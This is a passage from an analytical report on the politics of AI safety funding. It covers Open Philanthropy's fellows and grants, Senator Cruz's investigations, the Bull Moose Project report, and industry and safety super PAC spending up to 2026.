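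These facts support the claim that the Centre was foreign and that it tried to influence American policy. But FARA also requires an agent working for a foreign principal. Cruz described the Centre as the principal and then concluded that it should register, although the duty to register falls on the agent. Treating the American branch or the staff who lobbied in Washington as agents of the British Centre would fix this problem, but it would make the case a narrower one about a think tank representing its own views.

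Cruz also seemed to suggest that the Centre was working for European governments. To support this, he would have needed evidence that a government directed or paid for its lobbying. A joint conference and "research collaborations" with the British institute are consistent with this, but universities and companies also collaborate with governments without taking orders from them.

He overstated the importance of two other connections. NIST cited the Centre several times in draft guidance on the misuse of AI, which shows that officials read its research. The Centre had also joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, but VentureBeat had reported in February that anyone could join for $1,000 a year.

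The passages were released without footnotes and do not mention Open Philanthropy or RAND. Cruz had moved from claiming that a billionaire was buying influence to claiming that foreigners were exporting regulation, and the evidence for one claim does not support the other. Garland had only two months left in office, and if his department decided not to open a case, that decision might not have become public.

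### Ben Buchanan's assignment from Georgetown

The records published in April 2026 concern a real assignment at the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). The documents, obtained by the Washington Examiner, show that Matheny, while working there, used the act to bring in Ben Buchanan and asked him to help with AI policy. Buchanan was a professor at Georgetown University and directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, the think tank Matheny had founded.

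The newspaper presented the hiring as an example of a donor's network at work. CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic at about the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Buchanan later helped design limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep such controls.

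The documents also show that Georgetown kept Buchanan on its payroll and covered his salary and benefits, and that the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. If the government repaid the full amount, as the newspaper's description implies, taxpayers paid for his work at the White House. Open Philanthropy's grants had helped to build the centre he came from but did not pay for his time in government. The cost-sharing terms in his written agreement would confirm whether the university bore any of the expense.

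This case shows that an adviser can stay on the payroll of an institution that a billionaire funds without the billionaire paying for his government work. It does not refute what the New York Post reported about other fellows, since reimbursement varies by agreement.

The hiring gives the critics a better argument. Matheny chose someone from the centre he had founded with Open Philanthropy's money, and an agency that recruits from its officials' former workplaces will hear from a narrow range of people. He may also have chosen Buchanan because he knew and trusted his work, which is how agencies commonly find people under the act. A list of any other candidates would help show how widely he searched.

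The chip controls are weak evidence that Buchanan was serving Anthropic. The company could gain from them because they hold back Chinese competitors, but many national security officials wanted them for their own reasons. Anthropic's 2025 letter shows that the company liked the policy, but it came after Buchanan's work and so doesn't show that the company had asked for it. The Examiner itself cautioned that ties to CSET do not mean the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's views.

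Buchanan told the newspaper that he had taken leave from his professorship and had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules". He said he answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Congress had passed the act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The payment records support his account of the arrangement, but they do not show whose instructions he followed. His emails with CSET and Open Philanthropy during the assignment could show whether either gave him any.

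## How the stories changed the argument over AI safety policy

When the House Science Committee discussed licensing in June 2023, Representative Zoe Lofgren doubted that Congress knew enough to design a good system, and Rumman Chowdhury feared that a strict one would stop students from experimenting. Those objections are equally strong whoever proposes the licences. Bordelon's October story included similar ones, such as Deborah Raji's warning that a fixation on catastrophe would produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. But his story was mainly about who paid the fellows, and that part interested most of the people who retold it.

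### From Politico to the Bull Moose Project

Four days after Politico published Bordelon's article, Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon had described "a powerful influence network" in the sentence she quoted, but had not called it secret there. Horizon had announced on social media that August that its new fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Lazzaro also attributed the fellowships to "Silicon Valley forces" and mentioned them alongside the nearly $69 million that five big technology companies had spent on federal lobbying in 2022. The critics in Bordelon's article had feared that the network would distract Congress from rules those companies disliked, whereas Lazzaro presented the network itself as a kind of technology lobbying. She left out the replies from Open Philanthropy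 and Horizon.

The Daily Caller News Foundation kept part of Open Philanthropy's reply but added party politics to the story. Bordelon's headline had described a "billionaire-backed network", while the newswire wrote of a "left-wing billionaire-backed philanthropic organization" and reported that Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. Their donations are good evidence of which party they wanted to win elections, but not of what the fellows believed. Two of the three senators the newswire named as working with Schumer were Republicans.

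The New American, a conservative magazine, claimed that companies were stoking fear to win policies "favorable to their bottom line", then accused Open Philanthropy of borrowing from "the authoritarian playbook" to expand government control. Its main expert was Raji, who wanted lawmakers to deal with privacy, misinformation and copyright. That would also take government rules, so she was a poor source for an argument against government control. The magazine put an Open Philanthropy grant to the Center for AI Safety at $5.2 billion. It almost certainly meant $5.2 million, since the grantmaker had not given away $5.2 billion in total.

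An April article in The Federalist (2024) described Open Philanthropy as paying for a movement that wanted "unprecedented government control over the AI industry". Its example was a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, a group it called "Open Philanthropy-linked". The bill would have let a new agency seize a model's weights and halt AI development in an emergency. Quoting those powers gave readers a specific proposal to judge on its merits, but the article was attacking Biden's order, which contained no such powers.

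By July 2024, according to Cruz, the New York Post had reported that Moskovitz was paying fellows at three federal bodies. That month, Cruz's press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024), attributed the funding to "Big Tech" rather than to a donor who had made his fortune in technology. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he argued that the executive order would "protect powerful and established AI companies".

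In his letter to RAND that September, Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND "assisted the White House in drafting" the order. He may have been referring to an internal meeting in October 2023, where the Washington Examiner quotes Matheny as saying that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. If so, Cruz's version was much stronger than Matheny's remarks, because research can inform an order without the researchers drafting any of it. RAND's spokesperson separately accepted that its staff had a role in the drafting, so Cruz may have been right that RAND helped draft the order but wrong that Matheny had admitted it.

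Cruz also tied the order to censorship and to donations to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Two months later he asked about foreign influence, and FedScoop reported that he called a British research centre "seemingly" focused "on left-wing social policy".

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, extended the charge from officials to the public. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that he blamed distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion plot financed by Moskovitz and by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This claim is much harder to prove than Bordelon's, because someone who fears losing a job to AI may never have heard of either man. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* made a similar argument about journalism, tracing money from Open Philanthropy to Tarbell, a programme that has placed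 reporters at NBC News, Bloomberg and other outlets.

In late April 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, brought these claims together in *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report on effective altruist donors and Anthropic. Its summary says fellowship programmes "embedded EA-aligned personnel" in Senate offices and federal departments. Bordelon had reported the placements along with Horizon's denial that it chose people for their beliefs. The summary leaves out the denial and presents the fellows' alignment with effective altruism as fact.

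### Two versions of the charge

People concerned with present harms said the network distracted Congress from products already in use and protected the leading AI companies. Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, made a broader version of this argument two weeks after Biden signed the order. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) described AI safety as the project of a well-funded community and said politicians now used the term for everyone's concerns about AI. He feared that people campaigning on work, housing and civil rights would lose by sharing the label.

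Chen took his precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In her account, the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence" turned reformers' attention to police procedure. Violence that followed the procedure became harder to challenge, and prisons grew. Chen thought that activists might likewise win audits and reporting requirements for AI while companies went on extracting data and weakening workers. The history shows how officials can narrow a demand when they adopt it. It is less clear that this would happen with AI, since an audit of hiring software might give campaigners the evidence they need to demand more.

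Republican critics said the network served Democratic control and blocked competition. Cruz cited Chen's essay in his Senate Commerce Committee letter to RAND, but only in a footnote about how Harris had defined AI risk. The rest of the essay would not have helped him, because Chen thought reporting requirements were too weak a remedy, while Cruz found the safety reports alarming and called the standards behind them "woke".

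Both groups distrusted the funders and thought safety rules would favour established companies. Raji told Politico that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Cruz made almost the same complaint about the executive order, but his complaint was much weaker because the order included no licensing.

Cruz and the critics focused on present harms disagreed about what government should do instead. Binding rules on privacy, copyright and biased software would mean more regulation than Cruz wanted, so he would have benefited if the network had distracted Congress from passing them. The partisan version of the criticism is also hard to reconcile with the Republican senators who took fellows, and with Josh Hawley, the Republican who helped write the Senate's main licensing proposal. The present-harms version avoids this problem because it does not depend on which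 party the donors support.

Some people who put present harms first also care about long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a European advocacy group, wrote that it took long-term risks seriously but rejected artificial general intelligence as "the sole focus". Someone with that view could support both audits of hiring software and tests for dangerous capabilities.

### When a funder's interests matter

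A proposal can be right even if its funder had a bad motive. If reports on very large training runs would give the government information it needs, they would do so even if an Anthropic shareholder had proposed them. Following the money, as DailyAI advised, might explain why RAND chose to study biological attacks, but it could not show whether AI helped the attackers.

A source's interests matter more when readers have to take a claim on trust. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind a computing threshold, but few people can check an adviser's private judgment that a model is dangerous, or a company's account of unpublished tests. Readers can reasonably ask for more evidence if the person making the claim stands to gain.

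Money can also distort a debate in which every argument is sound. A senator might hear the same advice from five experts who all owe their jobs to one donor. Even if none of them is lying, the donor may have hired them because they already agreed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of five people who reached the same view separately. The funding does not make the advice wrong, but the senator can allow for its influence only if someone mentions the donor, which is a good reason to disclose it.

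### What AI policy experts said about capture

The most detailed study of how AI companies influence American policy came out of RAND itself. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 conference paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reported on 17 interviews with experts such as congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. Under its definition, regulatory capture requires both industry influence and a policy that harms the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good rule does not count.

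The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. These were the six they named most often, with donations for comparison:

| Channel | What industry does | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies through meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
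| Academic capture | Shapes research through money, computing power or jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds facts or releases only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefits from officials' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsors content and events, or cultivates journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money, hospitality or prestige | 4 |

In an interview about companies, a former congressional staffer said they thought extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to adopt "the most extreme" regulation, the opposite of what Republican critics feared from Horizon. The staffer also said that industry could support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". A foundation can do this too, and the critics' worry about Open Philanthropy is closer to this than to bribery or orders.

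Most of the experts interviewed feared that industry capture would lead to weak AI rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two doubted that this was happening. One said that AI developers did not yet have enough of a business to protect. The other said that barriers to entry meant little when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

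Kevin Wei, the lead author, was a fellow at RAND, and the other three authors were at Harvard. The work took place in Jeff Alstott's centre, and gifts from RAND supporters paid for it. The paper does not name the supporters, but Open Philanthropy was among the centre's donors, which is a reason to look closely at the study's design. The team found some interviewees through people they knew, and they studied only corporate influence. They acknowledged that other interests can shape policy, but their counts do not measure influence by foundations, which is what critics accused Open Philanthropy of. Two of the Harvard authors coded the transcripts independently and rarely disagreed, so the counts do not depend on Wei's judgment alone.

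In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied news coverage of major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Because the researchers relied on news coverage, their study is likely to overrepresent methods that journalists notice relative to private ones.

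### Who would gain from licensing

RAND's link to licensing was stronger than Alstott's Senate testimony suggests. Bordelon reported, in a passage of the October story that Naked Capitalism reproduced, that Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal in April 2023 to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group founded by another billionaire, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Alstott wanted Congress to pass requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. The unsigned licensing proposal from about the same time, which anticipated several of Matheny's recommendations, may be the document Alstott attached.

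Supporters and critics would both accept his phrase as a description of what licences do. Someone who thinks an advanced model could help kill millions of people would want the law to limit how many organizations can build one, while someone who thinks that danger is speculative would see the law as handing a market to a few companies for little benefit. Much of the quarrel between Open Philanthropy's defenders and its critics comes from this difference, which more information about grants could not resolve.

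They also disagree about who would bear the cost, which is easier to investigate. If a licence cost $10 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, it would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run and double the cost of a $10 million one. If the law covers only the billion-dollar runs, Mike Levine is right that it mainly burdens rich companies. If it also covers the smaller run, it could shut out a start-up, as Raji feared. But a six-month wait for approval might hurt a market leader more than the expense, or might protect it from a rival whose model was waiting in the same queue.

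The companies' own behaviour is mixed evidence that they wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors. Sam Altman asked the Senate for licences in 2023, yet OpenAI lobbied in Europe to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the EU's AI law. A company seeking such a barrier might have welcomed both licences and the strictest EU rules. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies support regulation more warmly in public than in private. One of their interviewees said a large firm may want its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to pay for them too.

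*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, yet it describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It expresses more concern about teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose work AI threatens. This weakens the claim that AI companies must have been behind the licensing campaign, though they might still have gained from it.

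Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is a good reason to check Levine's claim by reading who a bill covers. A licence for facial recognition would burden small firms whether or not a donor owned AI shares.

### Reactions among effective altruists

Some effective altruists treated the October story as hostile journalism. They complained that Bordelon demanded less of the movement's critics than of its defenders. One reader thought Levine made a good point about small companies and was frustrated that Bordelon reported that experts disagreed without giving an argument against it.

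Others accepted some of the criticism, including points beyond investments and board seats. One reader asked whether the movement's funders had become too attached to their influence inside AI companies, citing the campaigner Holly Elmore. She had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns to pause AI development because they might lose access to the companies. In her account, closeness to the companies had made the funders too timid, whereas Cruz thought it had made them push for too much regulation. The same reader wondered how people working on catastrophic risk could visibly cooperate with those working on present harms. Another reader objected that the movement carefully measured the results of its health charities but had little comparable evidence for its spending on AI safety.

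In a separate online discussion, one participant claimed that Open Philanthropy avoided policy groups that were even slightly right of centre because Moskovitz was active in Democratic politics. Another replied that Horizon deliberately placed fellows with both parties. The first participant agreed that Open Philanthropy funded bipartisan work, but guessed that Horizon would risk its funding if it became associated with the right, but not with the left. The participant admitted this was hearsay. If true, it supports part of the Republican charge, though it describes a donor protecting his reputation more than a plan to control AI.

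*We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, an essay in AI Frontiers, grants that there is "plenty to critique" about the AI safety community. It rejects the common picture of safety advocates as enemies of technology, since many are enthusiasts who adopt new products early and like risky bets with large payoffs.

### The Bull Moose figures

The number in the title of the Bull Moose report combines $5.9 billion that donors have given with $37.8 billion they have promised, so about 86% of it has not yet been spent. Much of the promised money depends on Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Those pledges are not legally binding, and the company's shares could lose value.

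The group and the New York Post, which covered the report, also described the same figures in incompatible ways:

| Account | The $5.9 billion | The 99.8% for Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Report summary | Money the donors have "deployed" | Share of more than $611 million in political giving by the whole donor network |
| Press release | $6 billion spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes" | Share of donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees |
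| New York Post | Money the donors have spent | Share of candidates who received money, out of $611 million that also went to dark money groups and AI safety organizations |

*Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, a press release by the group's president, Buzzetti, contains the least defensible claim, which concerns the $5.9 billion. About two-thirds of that money is the $3.9 billion that Coefficient Giving has distributed in grants, much of it for global health and farm animals. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced it would give $1 billion that year to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. Even if the $5.9 billion included all $611 million in political giving, political giving would be only about a tenth of the total. Buzzetti also called the effective altruist groups "backed by Anthropic", although Open Philanthropy was making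 grants years before Anthropic existed.

*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a Pixel Envy blog post on the Post's article, pointed out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. It also noted that the Post had quoted the director of Build American AI, an industry-funded group, without mentioning who paid for it. Those are fair complaints about disclosure, but they again concern who is behind a claim, and the report's figures would be just as misleading if the group had no such connections.

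A stronger argument about the same money is nonpartisan. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. The Next Web argued that independent scrutiny of AI was therefore coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Pirate Wires expects a few grantmakers close to effective altruism, including Coefficient Giving, to direct much of this giving. Some effective altruists have also warned that the new money will be biased towards Anthropic. Researchers who depend on it might readily criticize an Anthropic model but hesitate to recommend a law that would halve the company's value.

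### Industry money on the other side

Supporters of AI regulation in turn accused companies of spending heavily to prevent it. Leading the Future, a network of political committees and advocacy groups that favours light regulation, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards.

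| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million in the second half of 2025 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Main known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz, Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway, Perplexity | Anthropic ($40 million); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Election spending by each side to June 2026 | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |

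The Public First donation figures come from the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The election spending figures come from Fortune (2026) and cover all "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" committees, so they may include spending by groups outside the two networks. Other totals vary because some trackers count only the main committee. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported in June that Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it still had $31.5 million in July after passing $20 million to affiliates.

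Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* gives a larger figure of more than $207 million from AI industry sources to federal recipients in the 2026 election cycle. It includes $42 million for Trump but also more than $15 million for one of Public First's committees, so it is not a total for opponents of regulation.

The two camps may also have had a donor in common. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's main donors, shares a surname with the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, an early supporter of Horizon. If the fund is his, he helped pay for both the fellows and a campaign against the rules that critics said the fellows were there to promote.

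The spending does not fit the claim that AI safety is a Democratic project either. According to Citation Needed, Public First's network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing Democrats. Some of the $8 million probably helped one Democrat against another in a primary. Still, a group trying to elect only Democrats would not have spent more supporting Republicans than supporting Democrats.

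Critics also objected to the industry side's methods. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) cited Taylor Lorenz's reporting in Wired on Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. Marketing agencies working for it had offered influencers sums such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. The newsletter Obsolete reported that a contractor for the same group had used AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had done this without its knowledge and that it had cut ties with the vendor.

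*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept, examined how the network moved its money. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the investigation, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The routing makes the spending harder for the public to trace than Open Philanthropy's published grants were.

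Think tanks on this side also have donors with interests. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* reported that the Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to support lighter regulation, had not disclosed that its board included Simone Coxe, whose family fortune comes largely from Nvidia shares. As with Moskovitz, this is a reason to check the institute's claims about data centres carefully, but it does not refute them.

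In 2024 Cruz was wrong to treat Open Philanthropy's money as money from AI companies. The critics' description has since become more accurate, because by 2026 the AI company Anthropic was the largest known donor to a campaign for AI safeguards. Those later donations are not evidence about who shaped Biden's order.

Some opponents of the industry did not want money from either company. Unions and progressive groups, including the American Federation of Teachers and the Working Families Party, set up the Guardrails Alliance PAC. Wimbish reported in The American Prospect that the PAC's first advertisements cost $250,000. The advertisements supported Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

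### Effects on votes, bills and staff

The two big networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to The Intercept, and he lost his primary in June. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI committees lost in November. Public First called the result a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats generally did well that year, so many of those candidates might have lost even without the argument over AI. Neither result shows what voters thought about effective altruism or Open Philanthropy's grants.

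There is little evidence that the Politico stories changed a vote or a bill. Their clearest effect was on congressional oversight, where Cruz cited them in letters to agencies and to RAND. The Blumenthal and Hawley framework did not become law, but few AI proposals in Congress have, and the two senators introduced another bill in 2025. Trump gave no specific reason for revoking Biden's order.

Sacks repeated the charge while advising the president, and according to the Bull Moose Project, Trump barred Anthropic from federal agencies and called its leaders "Leftwing nut jobs". Years of stories about left-wing AI donors could plausibly have made the ban easier to defend. But Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about military uses of AI, which alone could explain the break. The Bull Moose Project's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026) claims that the group's reports "meaningfully moved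 the conversation on the right", but cites no decision that changed because of them.

Matheny left Anthropic's trust in the month of the RAND story. This is the personnel decision the stories are most likely to have influenced, though the RAND story may not have caused it. Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND, and Horizon kept placing fellows. Republican offices that believed the partisan version of the charge could have stopped taking fellows, but Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who entered the Senate in January 2025, more than a year after the stories, took one.
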